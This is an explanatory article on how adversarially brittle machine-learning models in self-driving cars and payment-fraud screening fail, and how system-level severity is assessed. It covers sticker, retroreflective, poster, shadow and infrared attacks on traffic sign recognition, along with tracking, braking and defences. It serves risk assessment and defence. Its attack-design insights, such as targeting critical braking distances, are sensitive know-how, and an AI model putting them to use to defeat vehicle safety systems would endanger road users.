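# Harms from adversarially brittle machine-learning models in driving and financial screening, and how their severity is assessed

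## How a brittle model's error can turn into harm

A brittle machine-learning model gives good answers on ordinary inputs but wrong ones after small or unusual changes to those inputs. Carmakers use machine-learning models to find signs, pedestrians and other vehicles in sensor data, and financial firms use them to pick out fraudulent payments and risky borrowers. In both settings, a larger system acts on the model's answer, and a wrong answer can harm people through what that system does, such as driving through a junction or refusing a payment.

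A brittle model can cause harm in four steps: an input is altered, the model makes an error, the system acts on that error, and someone suffers a loss. For example, mud covers part of a stop sign, the car's detection model misses the sign, the car drives over the stop line, and it hits a cyclist who had right of way. On an empty road, the same first three steps would have harmed no one. The car would also have stopped despite the model's error if its software had kept track of the sign from a moment earlier.

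### Accident and attack

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes brittleness as performance that degrades when inputs differ from a model's training data, and distinguishes four kinds of difference. Three are incidental. The inputs may look unfamiliar while the task stays the same, as when snow sticks to a sign. The base rates may change, as when fraud doubles over a holiday. The relation between input and correct answer may also change over time, as when a shopping pattern that once indicated a stolen card becomes normal. In the fourth kind, someone chooses an input because it makes the model fail.

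When no attacker is involved, errors in financial screening tend to have mundane causes, such as a late data feed or a blank field. In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) tested models on seven tabular datasets, several of them about credit, with groups of fields missing or noisy. Some confident predictions flipped, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones would. If a reviewer had time to check only a fifth of the cases, ranking them by the researchers' stress test would catch 88.9% of the confident but brittle predictions, compared with 31.8% to 37.4% for standard scores based on the model's output.

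### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model go wrong. In evasion, someone alters an input at the time of use so that the model misses what it should catch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early cases to 2004, when researchers demonstrated them against spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks.

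Researchers usually limit the attacker to a perturbation budget, a cap on how much the altered input may differ from the original. The cap can apply to the largest change in any one pixel or field, to the overall size of the change, or to the number of pixels or fields changed.

An invented example shows how little an attacker may need to alter an image. A detector reads 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero, the decision boundary. A photograph of a real stop sign scores +0.5.

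The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01. They use the full amount, darkening pixels that have a positive weight and brightening those that have a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.5, and the detector reports no sign. No pixel has changed by more than about two and a half steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.01, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out.

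In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that models are so commonly vulnerable to small input changes because the combined effect of those changes grows with the number of input elements, even when the cap on the change to each element stays fixed. Outside the laboratory, an attacker rarely controls every pixel, but might put stickers on a road sign. A payment record has far fewer fields than an image has pixels, and must still be valid after it is altered, so an evader generally has to make larger changes to fewer values.

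The attack in the example was a white-box attack, because the attacker knew every weight. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's inner workings and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Such attacks can still be practical, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. But queries can be hard to make in payment fraud, where a thousand trial payments would require stolen cards. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that investigators may block a card some time after the model has let its payment through, so the fraudster cannot take an accepted payment as proof of success.

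An attacker who can send only a few queries to the target model can use a transfer attack. They design the adversarial example on a substitute model that they can inspect, then try it on the target. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that different models for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries, which would explain why transfer attacks often work.

*Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of attacks on autonomous cars, defines white-box and black-box access separately for the model and for the whole car. An attacker may have every weight of the sign detector but know nothing about the software that decides when to brake.

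### From the sensor to the brakes

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks against driving AI, describes the usual self-driving system as a series of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply successive frames of data. A detection model marks the objects in each frame. Tracking software links these detections over time, so that a pedestrian who goes undetected in one frame is not immediately dropped from the car's record of its surroundings. A prediction module estimates where each object is heading. A planning module picks a path and a speed, and a control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Some newer systems merge several of these modules into a single network.

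The car's movement changes what its sensors pick up next. A closed-loop test includes this feedback; running recorded video through a detector does not.

A human may be one more stage between the model's error and any harm. In a Level 2 car, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, while a Level 4 robotaxi has no such driver.

### From the score to the customer

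In the kind of fraud-screening system that *ARMS* (2020) covers, a model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, typically its estimated probability of fraud, and a set of rules then accepts the payment, raises an alert or declines it. The rules can also depend on details of the payment, such as its size, so a large transfer may trigger an alert at a score that would let a small one through.

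An alert may go first to the customer's phone. If the customer does not answer, or the payment does not qualify for automatic handling, a fraud analyst investigates. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), which deals with credit cards, the findings usually become new rules or training data for the detection system.

The bank has to choose the score above which the system raises an alert. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes the problems caused by setting this threshold too low or too high. If it is too low, honest customers receive alerts and the analysts run out of time. The system then drops alerts, including some for real fraud, and the dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of capacity. If the threshold is too high, more fraud goes through without an alert.

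Appeals often come too late to undo the damage. On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, a payment settles within seconds and the sending bank cannot reverse it. Victims can ask for their money back, but the central bank's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value of accepted claims in 2025 (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026, *PixSim*). Customers wrongly suspected of fraud also have a remedy. Since September 2026, a customer whom a bank has marked as a suspected fraudster can contest the marking and must get a decision within seven days.

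Credit screening follows the same steps more slowly. The lender scores an application, compares the score with a cutoff, and then approves the application, refuses it, or refers it to staff. A refused applicant may ask for a review.

### False negatives and false positives

A false negative occurs when the model misses something real, such as a pedestrian, a stop sign, a fraudulent payment, or a borrower who will not repay. A false positive occurs when the model reports something that isn't there, such as an obstacle in an empty lane, fraud in a legitimate payment, or high risk in an applicant who would repay.

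An attacker may want a model to produce false negatives or false positives. Lunghi and colleagues note that fraudsters mostly seek false negatives, which let the fraud through, but that an attacker can also use false positives to deny honest users the service. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) typically link missed objects to collisions and phantom objects to braking.

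The severity of a false negative or a false positive depends on the driving situation. A detector that loses a pedestrian for three frames at 80 metres will usually have many more frames in which to find them. If the same lapse happens at 10 metres, a car travelling at 30 mph covers the remaining distance in about three quarters of a second. Braking suddenly for an object that isn't there is unpleasant on an empty road but dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

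The harm from errors in payment screening varies just as much. Wrongly blocking a shoe purchase wastes a few minutes of the customer's time, while wrongly blocking a rent payment may do much more harm. A missed fraud might involve 20 reais (a few US dollars), or it might resemble the case that Zeimarani and colleagues take from a central bank training deck, in which 863,000 reais from five victims passed through a chain of accounts in under five hours.

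### Model-level and system-level results

An attack's model-level success rate is the share of single inputs or video frames on which it fools the model. Its system-level effect is what the whole car or screening process does as a result. An attack can have a high model-level success rate and no system-level effect.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested well-known attacks that hide stop signs from camera detectors. They measured how often each attack worked on a printed sign at various distances, then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The best attack had a success rate of about 71%, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

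An attack's success rate, averaged over all distances, can hide how often it fails when the car is close enough to the sign to need to brake. One attack succeeded 53% of the time overall, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, so the tracker had registered the sign in time. This doesn't show that such attacks are harmless, because the simulated car did run stop signs when Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and the rest of its software.

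Few researchers had tested whether attacks on a model affect the whole driving system. Shen and colleagues found some form of system-level testing in only 25.4% of the work they surveyed, and in 7.4% of the work on camera object detection, the most popular target. They also cite an estimate that even an attack with a 98% success rate against a detector can fail to affect tracking. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still gives this gap as a reason for new closed-loop experiments, though it also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface caused a lane-centring system to steer out of its lane within the driver's reaction time.

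Later modules can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the system detects a moving vehicle that isn't there, at medium range, too far away to force the car to brake by itself. The prediction module extends the false vehicle's path forward until it conflicts with the car's, and the planner makes the car brake hard.

In banking, too, the same model can lead to different losses. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Pix with one scoring model and one fixed rule for alerts and blocks, and changed only the number of analysts. Victims lost 12% of the money at stake with six analysts and 32% with three. The losses rose because, with three analysts, 77% of alerts expired before anyone looked at them, and a payment goes through when its alert expires. The number of wrongful refusals over 20 days fell from about 404 to 127, since fewer legitimate payments reached an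 analyst who might refuse them. The analysts' speed and accuracy are assumptions, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size.

A better model-level score did not guarantee smaller losses either. The researchers measured ranking quality by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random fraudulent payment above a random honest one. Removing the payment amount from the model's inputs raised its AUC from 0.94 to 0.99, but losses under the same rule rose from 12% to 15%. AUC averages over millions of honest payments, whereas the bank acts only on the few payments with the highest scores.

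### Likelihood and severity

Severity is how bad the outcome of a failure would be, and likelihood is how probable the failure is. Vassilev and colleagues define risk in terms of both. An error rate doesn't reflect severity, because each failure counts as one error. A car slowing slightly for a phantom obstacle once a week is a likely and mild failure, while failing to detect a child on a crossing may be extremely rare but is about as severe as a failure can be.

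An attack's success rate is the chance that the attack fools the model once somebody has mounted it. It does not measure how likely harm is or how severe it would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that one drive in a million passes a tampered stop sign, that the tampering defeats the detector 70% of the time, and that one in ten of those errors makes the car cross the stop line. Then seven drives in 100 million end in a violation, and this figure does not account for whether anyone was crossing.

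The hardest figure to estimate is how often the input that triggers the error will occur. Past frequency is a reasonable guide for snow or a broken data feed. It is less reliable for attacks, because attackers respond to incentives and to each other, and a method that nobody used last year may be common next year. Their incentives also differ, since a fraudster earns money from each success, while most people who deface a road sign earn nothing.

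Attackers do not necessarily use the methods that researchers study most. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these without optimisation, using simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

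## Misread traffic signs in production cars

Anyone who can reach a road sign can put a sticker on it, and since 2017 researchers have designed stickers that make sign-reading models fail. They often report fooling a model in more than half of video frames, and sometimes in more than 80%. When one team tried three of the best-known attacks on production cars, nearly all attempts failed. Newer attacks have fooled production cars far more often, though their designers tried each on only two cars.

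Many new cars have a traffic sign recognition system, which reads signs through a camera. In some cars the system only displays the speed limit to the driver. In others the car also slows down or stops in response to what the system reads.

### The attacks

The best-known early attack is Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers, which look like graffiti to a passer-by, on a stop sign to make a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A pattern that works in one photograph may fail once the camera moves, so RP2 searches for a single pattern that works on average across many photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. It also favours small changes and printable colours. The model misread the sign as intended in every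 laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

The model in that test was a classifier, which labels an image already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which finds the sign in the whole scene. According to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), the RP2 signs did not fool two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The RP2 team then changed the algorithm to lower the highest stop-sign probability the detector gave anywhere in the scene until it fell below the threshold for reporting a sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) that the new stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO in 63.5% of outdoor video frames. They left tests on real autonomous vehicles to future work.

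*Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB, 2018) describes two kinds of attack on detectors. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a stop sign (a false negative). An appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there (a false positive). Another attack, "Fooling the Eyes" (FTE, 2022), also works on speed limit signs.

The SIB paper measures the share of video frames in which an attack fools the detector, and many researchers still report model-level rates like this.

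### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They withhold the cars' names, calling them C1 to C4, but estimate that their tests cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

The researchers could not inspect the cars' models, so they used transfer attacks, designing the patterns on YOLO and Faster R-CNN instead. They printed the patterns, which targeted a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, and drove the cars towards them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version three times, and judged success by the sign that appeared on the car's display.

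Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) fooled the car, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both targeted C2's recognition of stop signs, and both were fully repeatable. No attack on a speed limit sign worked on any car. UC Irvine (2025), where much of the research took place, announced the study as a demonstration that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles, which is accurate for C2 but not for the other three cars.

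The two averages measure slightly different things. The older one comes largely from tests on single frames and on models the researchers had chosen themselves, while the newer one comes from tests over whole approaches to a sign, in cars whose models the attackers had never seen. Either difference could account for much of the drop.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that production cars often keep traffic signs in memory for much longer than ordinary tracking software would, a design they call spatial memorization. Once the system recognises a sign, it keeps it in memory until the car no longer needs to react to it, for example after driving past. C2, C3 and C4 kept a sign in memory for up to 60 seconds, while C1 did not use spatial memorization.

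Because this design stores a sign after a single moment of recognition, an attack that hides a real sign must work for the car's whole approach, while an attack that makes a fake sign appear has to work only once.

To calculate the effect, the researchers divide the approach into n segments. The attack's success rates in those segments are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, so its system-level success rate, SysHA, is the product of the rates:

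SysHA = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. Its system-level success rate, SysAA, is therefore:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose that an attack has an 80% success rate in each of five segments. If it is a hiding attack, it succeeds against the whole system 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. If it is an appearing attack, it fails in all five segments only 0.2⁵ = 0.03% of the time, so it almost always succeeds. The same calculation for other success rates gives these results:

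| Success rate in each of five segments | Hiding a sign (SysHA) | Inventing a sign (SysAA) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77% | almost 100% |

A single weak segment can defeat a hiding attack. An attack that succeeds 95% of the time in four segments and 10% of the time in the fifth has an average success rate of 78%, but it succeeds against a car with memory only 8% of the time.

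When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the results of existing attacks in this way, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. They also found that the gap between hiding and appearing attacks could exceed 93 percentage points. Ningfei Wang, the lead author, told UC Irvine that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. But a sticker that fools the detector at 30 metres is probably more likely than usual to fool it at 25 metres. This makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed than SysHA implies, and appearing attacks less likely to succeed than SysAA implies. In the extreme case, where the 80% attack works either in every segment or in none, both figures would be 80%. At the same segment rates, hiding a sign would still never be easier than making a false one appear,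 and a hiding attack could never succeed more often than it does in its weakest segment.

### Why memory is only part of the explanation

Something other than memory must have protected C1, which had no memory yet resisted every attack. If memory were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to deceive with a hiding attack. C2 had memory and was the only car that the attacks fooled. This does not contradict the formulas, because memory makes hiding a sign harder but not impossible, and makes faking one easier.

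The most likely explanation is that the attacks did not transfer to C1's model. Patterns that researchers optimise pixel by pixel can depend heavily on the model they were designed for. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SIB's fake stop sign on eight detectors. The sign fooled the version of YOLO it was designed for in 98.6% of cases. On the other seven, its success rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%, and it was below 7% on six of them.

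Published rates may also be too high because researchers tested attacks on weak models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) note that many papers reuse the same few small networks, including the one from the original RP2 study. They designed new attacks for these networks and for five general-purpose ones, which were much harder to fool. They also pinned altered stop signs to a wall and moved a camera towards them. An inconspicuous attack fooled the small RP2 network in 100% of frames when it was trained on American signs, but an attack designed by the same method succeeded in only 1.7% when the network was trained on German signs.

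The car tests also have limits. Over the same stretch of road, a camera records a sixth as many frames at 30 mph as at 5 mph, so the detector has fewer chances to recognise a sign. Hiding attacks may therefore work better at normal speeds than they did in the tests, and appearing attacks may work worse. All the tests took place in bright daylight. Three repeats are too few to rule out a weak attack, because an attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time. The 30 combinations covered only four cars, so one more vulnerable model could have changed the average considerably.

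### Newer attacks on production cars

In late 2025, two teams reported much higher success rates on cars. One team kept cars from detecting a speed limit sign at night, and the other made cars detect nonexistent signs during the day.

The night attack uses retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source and is used in road signs to make them shine in headlights. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, stuck small patches of it on signs, matching the colour underneath. The patches blend in by day but stand out to a car's camera in headlights. Fifty people rated on a five-point scale how unnatural the signs looked. The patched signs scored 2.04, close to the 1.81 for unaltered signs, while earlier patch attacks scored at least 3.69.

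The researchers then tested the patches on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note, driving each car towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times at 5 km/h. Without the patches, the Yaris recognised the sign in 95% of runs and the e-Note in 90%. With them, recognition fell to 40% and 25%. The attack therefore succeeded in 60% and 75% of runs, although the cars would have missed the sign in a few of those runs anyway. When the Yaris missed the sign, it kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h. The e-Note misread the sign as 60 km/h.

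Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that the attack works despite a car's memory because the patches reflect headlights back at the car from almost any angle, which keeps the pattern visible to the camera throughout the approach. Their measurements on research models support this for speed limit signs. In tests with a US 65 mph sign, the patches fooled one detector in 100% of frames in every five-metre segment between 50 and 15 metres from the sign, at all three speeds tested. SysHA would also be 100%, so memory would give no protection.

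Stop signs gave less consistent results. Against another research model at 25 km/h, the success rate ranged from 28% in the nearest segment to about 96% further away, and averaged 78%. Multiplying the rates for the seven segments gives a SysHA of only 11%. The researchers did not try to hide a stop sign from either production car, so the 60% and 75% rates for those cars do not cover stop signs.

Ma and colleagues' daytime attack, DiffSign, used an image generator to make posters that a person would take for a logo or street art but a sign recognition system would classify as a traffic sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign image contained the real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign. Only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might still notice something odd.

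The team designed the posters using YOLO and tried them on two production cars from leading brands. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers drove past each poster ten times in each scenario, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. They moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

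DiffSign also shows how a car's memory for signs helps an attacker who wants it to detect a fake one. Its fake stop sign fooled a research detector in only 47.8% of frames at night. Ma and colleagues estimate that it would still succeed every time against a car with memory, because the car needs to recognise it only once.

However, recognition may come too late to affect the car. Ma and colleagues put DiffSign and older fake stop signs into a driving simulator and ran each test ten times. The simulated car stopped for DiffSign in every run and never stopped for the older signs. The detector did recognise one of the older signs, SIB's, but only from about 15 metres away, which was too late. This would still count as a success under SysAA, which does not take into account where the recognition happens.

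The results on production cars fit the prediction that making a car detect a nonexistent sign is easier than hiding a real one. However, the two teams used different cars, signs and lighting, so this is not a controlled comparison. A fair test would use hiding and appearing attacks that are similarly effective against the model alone, and run both on the same car.

### Shadows, light and snow

An attacker may not need to stick anything to a sign to make a model misread it. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) describes earlier attacks that used shadows and flashlight beams, and proposes sticking a fallen leaf to the sign instead. Anyone who finds the leaf would probably assume it came from a nearby tree. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) uses patches of snow, which can make models misread signs that drivers still read easily.

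These attacks resemble what happens when leaves or snow partly cover a sign. However, their success rates do not measure how often real leaves or snow cause errors, because a search algorithm chooses the most damaging position for each patch. Snow that lands at random is usually less likely to cause an error, though it can fall on thousands of signs at once.

Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, digitally added shadows, patches of light and obstructions to images of signs. Networks with a spatial transformer, which can shift, rotate or rescale the image before classification, were the most resistant. However, this protection is not reliable. When Pavlitska and colleagues moved a camera towards printed signs, their attacks on this type of network had a 0% success rate in three of the four tests and 100% in the other.

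A shadow that fools a model in one image may not fool a car with memory, which captures many images of the sign as it approaches. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, therefore designed shadows for whole image sequences. Each shadow keeps the same shape and darkness but changes size as the car gets closer. This is nearer to what an attacker would need to hide a sign from C2, C3 or C4, although the researchers worked with image sequences, not a production car.

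Infrared light can fool a camera without being visible to people. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) printed a pattern on transparent film and projected it onto signs with an infrared flashlight, using equipment that cost less than $50. The attack had success rates of up to 100% against sign recognition models, including in tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. It works only if the car's camera has no infrared filter. The researchers say this is common because filters cost money and make it harder to see in low light. To design the pattern, the attacker needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to each sign. Zimmer and colleagues reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others.

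Some defences work well against the attack they were built for. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) presents a system that repaints parts of the image affected by patches of light before a model reads the sign. The system improved accuracy under attack by an average of 54.8% across three widely used models. Against retroreflective patches, Tsuruoka and colleagues put one polarising filter on the headlights and another on the camera. The filters eliminated the attack on stop signs, but a quarter of the attacks on a speed limit sign still worked against one type of model. Carmakers would have to change both the headlights and the camera, and the filters would do nothing against a poster in daylight.

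### Which misread signs do the most harm?

A hidden stop sign can have the worst immediate consequences, because the car may enter a junction without giving way. This depends partly on whether the system recognises the sign in time to stop. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) notes that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign can still sense cross traffic and brake. This backup is weakest where a building or parked van hides the crossing vehicle until the last moment. In a car that leaves stopping to the driver, the driver would also have to miss the sign.

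A hidden speed limit is usually less dangerous at any one moment, but the error can last until the next sign. The Yaris and the e-Note displayed 50 and 60 km/h where the limit was 30. At those speeds, a car has 2.8 or 4 times as much kinetic energy as at 30 km/h, which makes hitting a pedestrian much more dangerous. The driver may correct the error or trust the display, especially at night on an unfamiliar road. The risk is more direct when the car sets its own speed from the signs it reads, as Tesla's Full Self-Driving does.

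The main danger from an invented sign comes from the vehicles behind. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that reads a 5 km/h limit on a highway, slows down sharply and is hit from the rear. An attacker also has many more places to invent a sign than to hide one, because hiding requires an existing sign, while a poster can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

A map of known signs would help more against hidden signs than against fake ones. If the camera misses a stop sign that is on the map, the car can stop anyway. But Zimmer and colleagues argue that a car whose camera reads 20 km/h where the map gives 80 will probably brake, because slowing down is the cautious response to conflicting information. Few cars check signs against a map. Tsuruoka and colleagues cite a survey in which 12 of 13 major carmakers relied only on cameras to recognise signs.

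Researchers do not yet know how hard a production car would brake for an invented sign. The tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, Tsuruoka and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all relied on what the dashboard or central display showed, and some cars display a speed limit without changing speed. Ma and colleagues' simulated car did stop, but it ran research software, and a carmaker may limit how sharply its cars brake for a sign alone.

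## When a missed stop sign or pedestrian leads to a violation or crash

Detection errors do the most damage in the stretch of road just before a self-driving car no longer has room to brake for a stop sign. In this stretch, often only 10 to 25 metres long, the detector has to find the sign and the tracking software has to register it. The car can miss the sign for most of its approach and still stop at the line, but if it first detects the sign in the last few metres, it will be too late to stop. To learn whether an attack works in this stretch, researchers put the detector into a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, and count violations and collisions instead of video frames with detection errors.

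### Braking distance

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops after a distance d:

d = v² / (2a)

Because the formula squares the speed, a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance. Wang and colleagues, who found that well-known attacks on stop signs did not make a simulated car run the sign, used a rate of 6 m/s² for hard braking and 3.4 m/s² for gentler braking. These rates give the following distances:

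| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) | Distance covered in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2 m | 3 m | 9 m |
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 27 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 31 m |

Real cars need a little more room to stop, because the software and brakes take time to respond. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2.7 metres at 30 mph.

A car that brakes gently has to detect the stop sign from further away, where the sign looks smaller and is harder to recognise. At 35 mph, gentle braking takes 16 metres more than hard braking, so an attack that fails against a car that brakes hard may succeed against one that brakes gently.

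Detecting a pedestrian too late to stop still helps. A car travelling at 30 mph that starts to brake hard 10 metres from a pedestrian hits them at about 17 mph, which makes a fatal injury much less likely.

### How tracking software registers and deletes objects

In each frame, the tracker predicts where each tracked object should be, based on the object's last position and velocity. It then matches these predictions with the detector's new results, usually by how much the predicted and detected boxes overlap. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, updates each object's estimated position and velocity.

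When a detection or a track has no match, the tracker applies one of two thresholds. It creates a track for a new object only after the detector has found the object in a set number of consecutive frames, which filters out brief false positives. It continues an existing track on predictions alone until the object has been missing for a set number of frames, then deletes the track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used thresholds of 0.2 seconds to create a track and 2 seconds to delete one, as earlier research had recommended. At 30 frames per second, that is 6 detections and 60 misses.

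Even an attack that hides an object in 98% of frames may not affect tracking, because one detection in 60 frames is enough to keep the track. If frames were independent, the attack would hide the object for a given run of 60 frames only 30% of the time. In practice, misses tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably higher.

Some trackers drop objects sooner. Wang and colleagues compared the 2-second setting with shorter ones from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The last two columns below assume 20 frames per second and independent frames.

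| Setting | Detections to create a track | Misses to delete it | Distance covered at 30 mph before deletion | Chance that an attack with 90% success causes that many misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 3 | 5 | 3 m | 59% |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 4 m | 53% |
| 2-second setting | 4 | 40 | 27 m | 1.5% |

Other designs fall in between. The tracker in *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) deletes an object after 20 missed frames, or sooner if the object has been visible too inconsistently. A longer limit protects against missed detections but also keeps a false object in the car's path for longer.

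Jia and colleagues designed a patch that exploits this persistence. Placed on the back of a vehicle, it hides the real bounding box and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box with the existing track and calculates that the vehicle is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the real vehicle may be too far from the predicted position to match. A parked car can then appear to cut in front for up to 2 seconds, or a car ahead can drop out of the tracker's results for 0.2 seconds.

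In 20 video clips, this attack needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the vehicle. The researchers altered recorded video, so they showed that the track was wrong, but not that a car would crash. The false cut-in seems the more serious of the two errors, because 2 seconds is long enough for a car to brake sharply, while a car at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres during the 0.2-second gap.

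### Why a high success rate was not enough

In an early closed-loop test of stop-sign attacks, Shen and colleagues showed how much a tracker can protect a car. Their simulated car used the 2-second setting and gentle braking. The strongest of the three attacks, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. It made the car run the sign at 10 mph, but the car stopped at every speed from 15 to 30 mph. The other two attacks caused no violations.

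Most of this follows from the braking and tracking figures. At 10 mph, the car covers 9 metres in 2 seconds and needs 3 metres to brake. The attack therefore had to hide the sign while the car was between about 12 and 3 metres away, which is close to the range where it worked best. At 15 mph, it would have had to start at about 20 metres, where it was less reliable.

Wang and colleagues tested higher speeds. They filmed their printed signs at the roadside from 45 metres to 4 metres away and calculated each detector's success rate in nine distance bands, using at least 400 frames per rate. In the simulator, the software had the sign's position and randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates. The researchers ran each combination of attack, detector and speed ten times, starting the car from different positions.

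They traced the failure of the older attacks to two design choices. The first was how the attackers chose the sizes of the sign on which to optimise their pattern. In a camera image, a sign's size s depends on its real size L, its distance D and the camera's focal length f:

s = L × f / D

A car that approaches a stop sign at 25 mph and takes 20 frames per second records about 36 frames between 40 and 20 metres from the sign. The sign's apparent size doubles over that distance. It doubles again between 20 and 10 metres, but the car records only about 18 frames there. The number of frames at each apparent size s is therefore proportional to 1/s², so the sign looks small in far more frames than it looks large. The older attacks gave every size equal weight.

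The other problem was that attackers chose the range of sign sizes without considering the car. Wang and colleagues define a system-critical range, which starts where the detector can first find an ordinary sign and ends at the braking distance. They tested one attack with two versions of its pattern, one optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels across and the other for signs 30 to 416 pixels across. The wider-range version hid the sign 98.6% of the time at 4 to 5 metres, where the car could no longer stop, but only 1% at 15 to 20 metres. The narrower-range version hid it 6.7% of the time at 4 to 5 metres and 81.1% at 15 to 20 metres.

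### Attacks aimed at the critical distances

SysAdv, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, corrects both design choices and can be added to existing attacks. They applied it to two attacks from the previous section, RP2 and Fooling the Eyes (FTE), and repeated the simulations with hard braking:

| Attack and detector | Success over all distances, before and after | Success in the critical range, before and after | Violations before | Violations after |
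|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

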